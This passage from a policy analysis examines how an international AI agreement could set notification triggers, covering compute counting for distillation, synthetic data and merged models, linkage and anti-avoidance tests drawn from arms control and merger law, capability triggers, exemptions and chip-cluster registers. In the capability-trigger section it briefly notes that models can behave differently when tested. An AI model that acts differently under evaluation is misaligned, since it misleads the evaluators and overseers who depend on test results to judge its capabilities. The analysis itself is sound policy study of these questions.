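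When one model learns from another, Casper and colleagues would count the development of both. They point out that DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, which excludes the cost of R1, the model from which V3 learned. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's pre-trained base, so each model is partly an ancestor of the other. An agreement that adds up the training runs of a model's ancestors should therefore state that each run counts once.

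The drawback of counting the teacher's compute is that it can require notices about very small models. A student small enough for a phone might take 10^22 FLOP to train, but if its teacher took 10^26, its total would be slightly more than 10^26. Other governments would learn little from a notice about the student that they hadn't learned from the notice about the teacher. New York's legislature avoided this problem in the version of the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, that it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a covered one only if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million, and at that price $5 million buys 5×10^24 FLOP. The distilled model in the running example would be below this floor.

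### Synthetic data

A model can also learn from an existing one by training on synthetic data. In distillation, as Epoch AI uses the word, the student model trains on the teacher's numerical scores for possible outputs, whereas with synthetic data it trains only on the finished text. The two methods are similar enough that a developer can choose between them partly for legal reasons.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data are not public, including compute for samples the developer throws away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data accounted for about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI, which calls this an extreme case. In the running example, a quarter of the pre-training run would be 2×10^24 FLOP, enough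 by itself to bring that run up to the threshold.

Synthetic data that anyone can access are exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell them from other public data. The exemption does not depend on who published the data, so a developer could post its own synthetic dataset online and stop counting the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues propose letting a developer exclude the compute behind any open resource it obtained free from others, but not behind one it had itself released shortly before development began, for instance within six months. A developer could still get around this rule by waiting six months, though its data would then come from an older model.

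Developers also make datasets for several models at once, and they generate much more text than they use. An agreement could divide the compute used to generate a shared dataset among the models or count all of it toward each. Counting all of it is safer for a threshold, because otherwise a developer could lower a model's total by assigning the data to other models that hardly needed it. With full counting, the reported totals would add up to more compute than the developer had used, so the notice would have to list shared datasets separately.

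Some newer uses of models in training fit none of these rules well. Epoch AI's examples include Kimi K2, whose developers used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also filter and grade text written by people. The Commission's general rule is that a developer should account for all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This rule is broad enough to include both uses, but the Commission's specific instructions on synthetic data are about generating it.

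### Model expansion and merging

In model expansion, a developer copies the parameters of a trained model into part of a larger one, adds new parameters and trains the result. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect estimates of the saving that range from 20 to 76 per cent. The highest is for an image model called DeiT-B. The same method saved 39 per cent on BERT-Base and 60 per cent on GPT-Base, both small language models, but it may not save as much on today's largest systems.

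One proposal would set the EU threshold for expanded models at 5×10^24 FLOP, or at 2×10^24 to allow for the largest saving. The lower threshold would cover too many models. If expansion saved only 20 per cent of the compute, an expanded model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 2.5×10^24, a quarter of the normal threshold.

The discounts are also difficult to combine. A developer can both enlarge a model and train it on a teacher model's outputs, but Pistillo and Villalobos treat each technique separately. If the parties multiplied the two discounts, the EU threshold would fall to 2×10^23 FLOP, based on experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge were not designed to measure these savings. It would be simpler to keep one fairly low threshold and require developers to state in each notice which techniques they used.

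The Commission's guidelines address part of the problem by including in a model's total the compute used to train any existing parameters that the developer merges, averages or starts from. An expanded model is therefore over the threshold if its stages add up to more than 10^25 FLOP, but a model that performs as well as a 10^25 FLOP model with half the compute is still below it.

The guidelines do not explain how to count compute when merged models have a common ancestor. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a model that took 8×10^24 FLOP to train, then merges them. Adding the full training history of each copy gives more than 1.6×10^25 FLOP, while counting their shared pre-training once gives only slightly more than 8×10^24. The second figure is the compute the developer used, so a treaty should require developers to count shared pre-training once.

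### Four tests of descent

These proposals use four kinds of linkage test. An agreement can add up all the compute used along a model's line of descent, compare a modification with the original, allow modifications up to a fixed amount, or give every derived model its parent's status.

California's SB 53 adds together the compute used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. The EU also counts compute cumulatively, with exclusions such as the parent model's compute in a distillation. Cumulative counting prevents a developer from staying under a compute threshold by dividing one model's training into stages.

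Under the European Commission's approach, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original posed systemic risk under the Act, the new model is presumed to do so too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The Commission chose a ratio because the same change requires more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated modifiers of large and small models differently. It expects few modifications to reach a third at present, and its *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional.

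Some proposals set a fixed allowance for modifying an existing model. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. The MIRI draft similarly limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, but it bans anything above that limit.

**Inheritance.** SB 1047 also had a category called "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with less fine-tuning than the allowance, and copies combined with other software. The first fix that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for distillation is also a rule of inheritance.

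The table applies each test to the running example. The fixed allowance is 3×10^24 FLOP, the same fraction of the hypothetical threshold as SB 1047's allowance was of its own threshold.

| Test | Main model after reinforcement learning | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Each run alone | 8×10^24 and 4×10^24 FLOP: no notice | 2×10^24 FLOP: no notice |
| Cumulative compute | 1.2×10^25 FLOP: notice | 1.4×10^25 FLOP: notice |
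| One-third ratio | 50 per cent: a new model if a stranger had done it | 17 per cent: no new model |
| Fixed allowance | Above the allowance, but the original was not covered | Within the allowance |
| Inheritance | Nothing to inherit | Covered only if the main model is |

Only the cumulative count shows that the main model has passed 10^25 FLOP. An allowance or a rule of inheritance applies only if the starting model is already covered, and the ratio determines whether a modifier has made a new model, which may still be small. An agreement that used these tests without a cumulative count would fail to cover a model that became large in stages.

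Treating related models as one can also reduce the number of notices. The Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a treaty copied this approach and required one notice per model, a developer could notify once and then build on a single pre-training run for years. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility of regulating model families instead of individual models. For notification, this would work if the developer had to update the family's notice whenever a new member used more than a set amount of additional compute.

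*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines do not clearly define a model, which leaves doubt about whether some modified models are regulated at all. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, suggests comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models, either directly with tests or indirectly with indicators that are easier to measure, such as the compute and data used for the modification. It concludes that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one, and leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers. The one-third ratio and the 15 per cent rule are therefore conventions that negotiators can adjust without contradicting any scientific finding.

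### Open models in strangers' hands

The tests differ most over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. Under a purely cumulative count, a student who fine-tunes it overnight has a model above that figure, and the student's government must give notice. An inheritance rule has the same effect. Governments would have to track down thousands of hobbyists or, more probably, would ignore this part of the agreement.

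The one-third ratio has the opposite fault. The larger the original model, the larger the modifications it exempts. A third of Llama's training compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for an entire model. Another developer could use 1.2×10^25 FLOP to improve Llama and still not count as the provider of the result.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the ratio with a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. Someone who modified Llama without being able to estimate its training compute would therefore become a provider after using 3.3×10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what a modifier who knew Llama's compute could use.

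The ratio also misses gradual change. Suppose three unconnected companies improve an open model in turn, each adding 30 per cent to the compute already in it. The total rises by a factor of 1.3^3, or about 2.2, but no company adds as much as a third. Pistillo and Villalobos add successive increases together for their 15 per cent rule, though the last company can do this only if the earlier ones have published what they did.

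A company that modifies a model may also choose its method to avoid the rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives an example involving the AI Act's test of "substantial modification", which applies to high-risk AI systems. A company that uses such a system could steer it through prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same.

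Under SB 53, a model's compute total includes the compute used to train the models it was derived from, but a person is a "frontier developer" only if they themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The student who fine-tuned Llama is therefore not a frontier developer, and neither is a company that adds 9×10^25 operations to someone else's model.

A low fixed floor seems better for a treaty. With a floor of 10^24 FLOP, anyone who used more than that to modify a covered model would have to report it, regardless of who made the original. At Pistillo and Villalobos's price, that much compute costs about $1 million, which is more than hobbyists spend but low enough to cover most serious development. The original developer and its partners would remain subject to the cumulative count, with no floor.

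Even this rule would miss small but important modifications, such as fine-tuning that gives a model expertise in biological weapons, and no compute test will reliably catch those. Enforcement also depends on knowing which model came from which. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to evade a threshold.

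### Divided projects

A developer can also stay below a threshold by giving parts of the work to others. In the running example, if each government looks only at what its own company did to the main model, neither sees a reportable run. (Splitting a single run between many small data centres is a different problem, which concerns hardware.)

Parties can count separate training runs and derived models together if they are controlled by the same people, follow a common plan, or fall within a set period. Merger law has long used these tests to determine a transaction's true size.

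Under the American merger-notification rules, one company controls another if it holds at least half of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. A test like this would connect the parent and subsidiary in the running example, but not two independent companies that had agreed to train a model together. Casper and colleagues address that case by treating legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. If the partners had a contract, this definition would prevent them from passing a half-finished model between them as an open release.

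A control test is harder to apply to state-owned companies. Read literally, it could add together every run by every state-owned company in China, including runs by direct competitors. European merger law avoids this by treating each economic unit with an independent power of decision as separate, so two state-owned companies with separate managements are not combined. In an AI agreement, this approach could create a loophole, because a government could ask two such companies to divide a project without signing anything.

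Common control is also not enough to show that two runs are connected. A large company may train a language model and a weather model in the same month, and adding the two runs together would give other governments no useful information. The agreement should also require a technical connection, such as shared parameters, one model's outputs in another's training data, or a plan to merge the results.

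A plan to combine separate training runs matters most when they are combined late. Suppose four companies each train one component with 3×10^24 FLOP and plan to merge them into one model. A cumulative count reaches 1.2×10^25 FLOP only at the merger, when almost all the training is over. If the agreement treats the common plan as the covered activity, notice is due before training starts on the first component. But the plan may exist only in private messages that inspectors from a rival state are unlikely to see.

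A fixed period requires less evidence. American merger rules add together asset purchases made from the same seller within 180 days. The EU's merger regulation treats transactions between the same parties within two years as one, dated to the last of them. Companies can wait until the period has expired, but an AI developer that waits would lose ground to competitors releasing new models every few months. The EU's choice of date would work poorly for AI, because notice would come only after the final run.

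### The Vienna Document

States have already tried to define when separate military activities form one exercise. The Vienna Document, which the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe last revised in 2011, requires 42 days' notice of a military exercise with at least 9,000 troops. At 13,000 troops, the state holding the exercise must also invite observers. The document counts troops together if they take part in the same exercise activity under a "single operational command".

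In September 2017, Russia and Belarus held an exercise called Zapad-2017. They announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers under the Vienna Document. Western governments believed the true number was far higher, and the German defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, put it above 100,000. These governments complained that Russia was running connected exercises at the same time and presenting them as separate. Russia rejected the larger figures. Before the next Zapad exercise, in 2021, it said up to 200,000 people would take part, but it reported much smaller numbers under the Vienna Document.

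The dispute was partly about facts, because Western governments couldn't count the troops with certainty. But even where the facts were clear, the wording let a state divide an exercise, because its general staff could give each part its own commander. An AI agreement that covered runs "under a single project lead" would have the same weakness, since a company could appoint two. Shared parameters are a better basis for a test because a developer can't remove that connection without losing the benefit of the earlier training.

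### Clauses that look to substance

Even if negotiators write these tests carefully, someone may arrange a project to comply with the wording but defeat its purpose. Domestic law often addresses this with a general anti-avoidance clause. Under the American merger rule, 16 CFR 801.90, the authorities must disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, and apply the law to the substance of the transaction.

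In one of the rule's examples, the owner of a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company, wants to sell them all to one buyer. The whole sale is large enough to require notification, but the parties split it into five contracts, each for four stores and below the threshold, and complete them on five successive days. The authorities can treat the five contracts as a single sale and require notification.

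In the running example, a similar clause would apply if the parent had moved the reinforcement learning to its subsidiary to stay below 10^25 FLOP, but not if it had moved the work because electricity was cheaper abroad. The compute and the finished model are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the company's reasons. American authorities can demand internal documents and take a company to court, but a government that suspects another government of dividing a project usually can't do either.

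Tax treaties use a more objective test. A 2017 convention on tax avoidance, now in force between many countries, allows a state to refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the circumstances, that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The state doesn't have to prove anyone's actual intent. However, it applies this test to taxpayers within its jurisdiction, not to the other government.

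For notification, the parties could go further and disregard the purpose of the runs. They could presume that runs count as one if they take place within two years, under common control or by agreement, and contribute to the same model or to models that share parameters or training outputs. A party that thought the runs were separate would have to explain why. The presumption can be broad for the same reason that a notification threshold can be low, but a ban would need a narrower one.

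## Tests based on purpose and capability

Compute is only a proxy for the risks that concern the parties, and a very large training run may only improve weather forecasts. Negotiators can instead base a clause on an activity's purpose or on the resulting system's capabilities. Weapons treaties have used purpose tests since the 1970s. Capability tests are newer, and the best-known thresholds for AI come from developers.

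### The general purpose criterion

Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A treaty that banned every such chemical would close ordinary factories, but one that banned only a list of finished poisons would not cover new ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. It counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

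The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement. The condition on types and quantities lets outsiders check whether a state's chemicals fit its stated purpose. If a state claimed that it needed a hundred tonnes of nerve agent to test gas masks, they could reject the claim because such tests don't require that much.

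The convention also lists chemicals in Schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check but do not limit the ban. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the criteria for Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list, include past use as a weapon and a high risk to the convention's aims.

In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent from the Novichok group. The agent was not on any of the Schedules, but the ban still covered the attack because, as CBW Events notes, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses it to harm people. However, the convention's declaration and verification rules for Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to Novichoks until the parties added them to that Schedule in November 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's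 *Updating the CWC*.

It was the first change to the annex. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected at first and agreed only after the other states accepted its proposal for further entries. The lists still had gaps. The agent used against the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 appears to have belonged to a branch of the Novichok family that the new entries do not cover. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asks whether the amendment solved the convention's compliance problems or only hid them for a while.

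This design uses a purpose test to define the ban, but its declaration duties depend heavily on lists and quantities because a government with a forbidden purpose will not announce it. If an AI agreement borrowed this design, its purpose clause would make a hidden activity a breach once others discovered it, but it wouldn't produce many notices.

### Research "specifically related" to a listed process

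Nuclear safeguards offer a closer precedent for notification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally focused on tracking nuclear material, but engineers can develop equipment such as a uranium centrifuge to an advanced stage without using any. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state can make with the agency, therefore also covers research.

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to give the location and a general description of research that is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. The duty applies if the research is "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of seven areas, which include enrichment, reactors and the reprocessing of spent fuel. The protocol excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", along with work on medical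 and agricultural applications, health and environmental effects, and improved maintenance.

For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes. The United States passed this duty on to companies and universities. In *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008), the Bureau of Industry and Security asks them to state how far a project has progressed, for instance whether it is a conceptual design or a prototype.

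The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) clarifies the line around basic research with a two-part test. A state should declare research if the research, when successful, would have a direct application and that application would relate directly, at least in part, to developing one of the listed processes. This covers a study of chemical reaction rates for use in reprocessing, but not similar chemistry to recover a medical isotope. Feasibility studies and computer simulations can also meet the test.

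The guidelines are not binding, and the agency admits that some cases need judgement and consultation. The test still works fairly well because the listed processes are physically distinctive and few laboratories work on them. AI research is harder to classify because a new training method can go from a paper to a product within weeks, and the same method may serve both a translation app and a frontier model. The exclusion for basic research would cover very little AI work if read strictly, but a great deal if laboratories could rely on their own stated motives.

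### The MIRI draft on research and intent

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research directly, but its two versions differ in scope. The version by Scher and colleagues restricts only research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. The online *Article VIII* omits "materially" and covers much more research.

| Subject | The paper | The online version |
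|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Covered if they would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required | Covered if they would improve capabilities or efficiency at all |
| AI other than machine learning | Covered if it would materially advance towards superintelligence | Covered |
| Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis | Exempt if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities | No express exemption |

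Both versions also restrict decentralised training methods and the development of better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body decides which restricted research may continue under monitoring and which must stop.

Officials applying the IAEA's rule identify which process a project serves, but Article VIII requires them to predict what its results would do, which the researchers themselves may not know.

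The draft also has a rule about intent. It defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No developer will declare that it aims to build such a system, so proving that intent would be close to impossible. The parties must therefore assume that development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the limits on training and the technical body has not authorised it. For example, a government found to have conducted a secret training run of 5×10^24 FLOP could not avoid this assumption by saying that it wanted a better translator.

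As written, the presumption cannot be rebutted. The developer in the running example exceeds the MIRI limit with its pre-training run alone. If that run were unauthorised, the parties would have to assume that the developer wanted an AI able to destroy humanity, even if it planned to sell accounting software. The run would already breach the training limits, so the presumption mostly makes the accusation more serious. If the developer could offer evidence of another purpose, the presumption would still deter secret runs nearly as well.

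The presumption also has no effect on research that stays within the limits. For that research, the parties have to rely on Article VIII and on their promise in Article I to "not engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI".

### Applying the tests to difficult projects

Suppose the engineers who run a chatbot find a way to cut the compute behind each answer by 30 per cent, and the method also works in training. They only wanted to lower the company's bills, so a test based on purpose would not cover the discovery. The online Article VIII covers it, and would do so even if the method only made the chatbot cheaper to run. The paper's version covers only "dramatic" savings and gives no numerical threshold. A company could argue that no single 30 per cent saving is dramatic, though six in succession would cut training compute by a factor of about 8.5. Large gains can also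 come from work with a narrow aim, as when research on machine translation produced the transformer.

Scher and colleagues anticipate accidents of this kind. Each party would have to set up secure channels for "reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries", so the duty starts when researchers find something, whatever they were looking for. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for by-products. A plant that unavoidably makes a Schedule 1 chemical does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is at most 3 per cent of its total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. An AI agreement could set a threshold, such as a halving of the training compute needed within a year, and require notice of any combination of discoveries that reaches it. The notice would have to give the size of the gain without the method, or companies would reveal trade secrets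 to their rivals.

A safety experiment can raise capability. For example, training a model to check its own reasoning so that it misleads users less often might also help it solve harder problems. Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. The IAEA faced the same overlap between safety and development. Its guidelines call for states to declare research on the safe operation of a reactor, since safety is part of the design, but not studies of the long-term health effects of low radiation doses. By analogy, a developer would report work that makes a model safer by changing it, but not a study of how chatbots affect their users.

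That seems right for notification. It would be a poor basis for a ban, particularly in the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have learned to make advanced AI safe. The technical body could allow research on making AI safe under monitoring, but the article itself should include that permission.

Evo 2, a narrow biology model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual approximation, its training took about 2.2×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the MIRI limit, so a similar model would need special permission. A model of viruses trained with 10^21 FLOP might be more useful to someone designing a pathogen, but it wouldn't need that permission. In the paper's version, Article VIII wouldn't apply to it either, because it has no general cognitive capabilities.

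This is not really a fault in a treaty against superintelligence, but an agreement also meant to prevent biological weapons would need a separate clause, perhaps one modelled on "types and quantities". It would be natural to ask about the type of training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and a developer that included them could be asked to explain why.

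### Triggers based on capability

A capability trigger starts a notification duty when a model reaches a stated result in an evaluation. It could cover the small virus model and the cheap fine-tuning runs that compute thresholds miss. The obvious triggers for a treaty to adopt are the thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies.

In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns giving people with only basic technical training significant help with known kinds of weapons. CB-2 concerns giving significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

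These thresholds describe dangers that governments care about, which a FLOP count does not. But words such as "many" and "significant" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, currently the company. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. A government could read the same evidence and disagree.

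OpenAI's most recent model shows how late a capability trigger can come. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. It confirmed the level on 1 September and began to release the model to selected customers two days later. A treaty that required notice on confirmation would have given other governments two days' warning before the release, while a "cannot rule out" trigger would have given them almost four weeks. CB-1 and CB-2 could use the same wording, which would also avoid some arguments about whether a model had reached the threshold. The treaty should include the thresholds in its own text, because a company can rewrite its policy at any time.

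Even the earlier date came after most or all of the training. Capability can't be tested until there is a model, so a capability result cannot by itself trigger notice before training begins. The MIRI draft therefore uses compute first and capability second. Once a run is large enough to need approval, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft gives no test for "worrisome", so a developer could not know in advance what would stop its run.

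Competent evaluators can also reach different results. Suppose the trigger is success on half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task at each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 20 per cent, while one who allows ten will report about 89 per cent if the attempts are independent. The agreement would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the software tools the model may use and the time allowed, and these terms would need updating as methods improve. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested, so a high score is stronger evidence of a capability than a low score is of its absence.

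The parties need a rule for which result counts when two evaluators disagree. The simplest rule is that a positive finding by any recognised evaluator triggers the duty to notify, and the notice must include both sets of results.

### Exemptions

An exemption reverses the purpose test by using an activity's purpose to exclude it from an agreement that would otherwise cover it. The party that claims the exemption usually holds most of the evidence of that purpose.

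The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. It binds only states that ratify it and does not require notice of training, but its exemptions show what governments ask to leave out. Cooper, Young and Choi (2024), in DataGuidance's *International: CoE Convention on AI*, explain that it covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with the rights the convention protects.

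The research exclusion makes sense in a human rights treaty, because a model that nobody uses yet affects few people. In a notification agreement, it would exempt every step of the running example, because every step happens before release. The security exclusions would be just as damaging, because a government could exempt its largest training run by placing it with a defence contractor, and other governments most want to hear about such runs.

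Powerful states have negotiated narrow duties before. The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, declares research under its Additional Protocol only if the work is for, done with or otherwise relevant to a state without them (UK government, 2024). That limit suits a system meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If the United States and China obtained a similar limit for AI, most notices would come from countries with little to report.

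The MIRI draft allows lighter monitoring of sensitive chip clusters, such as those of intelligence agencies, but the treaty's staff must still be able to establish that nobody is using them for dangerous AI work. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties may think this unfair. It is still a better model than excluding military sites entirely. A state could report that a military run exists and roughly how large it is, but withhold its purpose and data.

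The draft also lets the treaty's bodies authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities considered safe. An exception can allow a supervised run above the ban threshold, or make approval the default for a smaller run. In the paper's version, the technical body grants exceptions, subject to a veto by the United States or China. In the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two-thirds of the Executive Council must approve them. In both versions, someone other than the developer decides, so a company can't exempt its own run by claiming afterwards that it was medical.

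Like a stock of chemicals, a model claimed to be exempt for medical use could be checked against its stated purpose. Its training data and size should fit that purpose, and a model that reads chest scans does not require trillions of words of text and computer code. The exemption should end if the developer later turns the model into a general assistant.

Safety evaluation needs only a narrow exemption, because most of it is inference and would not count as training. But evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to find out how much harm it could do if misused, and this can produce a more dangerous model than the one they were given. An agreement could exempt this fine-tuning on condition that the evaluators delete the modified copy or keep it under the same security as a covered system.

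### A number backed by a general clause

The parties could combine these approaches by using a compute threshold for routine notices and adding a general clause for activities that the threshold does not cover. The clause might apply to any AI development whose scale, data or design is inconsistent with its stated purpose.

The case for adding such a test is that fixed lists go out of date, and AI changes much faster than chemical or nuclear technology. The first change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on chemicals came 22 years after the convention entered into force. The IAEA's Board of Governors can amend the Additional Protocol's lists of activities and equipment on expert advice, and amendments take effect after four months. VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), a report from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, found that nobody had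 used this power in a quarter of a century, although technology had advanced.

The objection to a general clause is that it invites selective accusation. Almost any large AI project could serve a forbidden purpose, so a government can accuse a rival and ignore the same work by an ally. Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for using numerical limits, arguing that they prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative wording. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Even with this limit, the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations in the 1980s, using seismic estimates that many seismologists disputed. Better measurements can settle a dispute about the size of a test, but it is much less clear what would settle one about intent.

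In 1993, American officials said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking Iran two chemicals for making weapons. Inspectors searched its containers in a Saudi port and found neither, and the affair caused lasting resentment in China. The search could disprove the charge because the officials had named particular chemicals on a particular ship, whereas no search could have disproved a charge that China intended to help Iran make weapons later.

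A general clause should therefore require the accuser to cite evidence that others can check, such as a mismatch between a declared medical project and its training data. The accused party should then have a duty to answer. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA may not draw conclusions from an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to explain it. The MIRI draft gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. With those limits, a general clause is worth having for notification, where a mistaken accusation usually leads only to an unnecessary explanation. For a ban, where a finding could lead to sanctions or worse, a numerical threshold should determine which activities are covered.

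These safeguards leave open who rules on a disputed answer. In the paper's version of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council does, and the United States and China each have a veto there. The veto prevents either country from using the council to condemn the other unfairly, but it also lets each country block a finding that it is in breach itself.

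## Attaching duties to chips, data centres and the states that host them

A government that reports a training run usually depends on the developer for the facts, whether the trigger is compute, purpose or capability. Chips leave separate evidence because someone has to buy, install and power them, often months before the first run begins, and an inspector can count them. One register entry also covers every run the chips perform for years afterwards. Drafters therefore attach duties to hardware as well as to training.

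Hardware also limits what a developer can train in secret, since a large run takes years on a few chips. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues therefore lets chips stay outside monitored facilities only in groups small enough that a forbidden run on one group would be "infeasibly slow".

Other governments could use a register of chips to work out how much training a country's companies can do, but not what they are training, so a register cannot replace notice of training runs.

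### The covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second (990 TFLOP/s). A covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 TFLOP/s. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between the machines is above 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three servers with eight H100s each would qualify just by being in the same building.

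Each party would have 120 days after the agreement entered into force to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and the party would update it at least every 90 days. The party would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within its own territory, and wait for approval. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own a covered cluster.

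The phrase "any set of AI chips" is too loose because, read literally, it covers chips that belong to unrelated owners in different cities. The drafters probably meant stockpiles, such as chips stored in a warehouse, and "any set of AI chips at one site or under one owner" would express that better.

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal also covered hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the hardware test as more than 10^20 operations per second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

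| | MIRI draft | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the cluster | Above 1.6×10^16 operations per second (16 H100s) | Above 10^20 operations per second (about 101,000 H100s) |
| Connection between chips | Same place, over 25 Gbit/s, or working together | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Compute at which a run needs a report | 10^22 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Time for a cluster at the limit to reach that compute | 18 days | 29 days |

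The times assume that the chips reach 40 per cent of their top speed, which is realistic for a large run. For the MIRI draft, the calculation is:

10^22 ÷ (1.584×10^16 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6×10^6 seconds ≈ 18 days

The two cluster thresholds differ by a factor of about 6,300, but in both texts a cluster just below the threshold could carry out a training run large enough to reach the reporting level within a month.

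At the same speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft bans training. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the chips' speed and cut the time to two and a half years, which is still slow enough to discourage most people. The hardware rule does much less to support the draft's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, because a developer could break that ban in six months with 16 H100s working at 16 bits, without anyone having to register the chips.

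A fixed hardware limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so eight of them would count as a covered cluster. A university with one eight-chip machine of that generation would have to move it into a declared facility. The drafters could avoid this by raising the limit over time, but a higher limit would let an unmonitored owner do more training.

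### The gap between small sites

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* reported a weakness in the definition. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. The drafters had chosen 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links between AI chips in a data centre but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or office. They assumed that nobody could train a large model over a slower connection.

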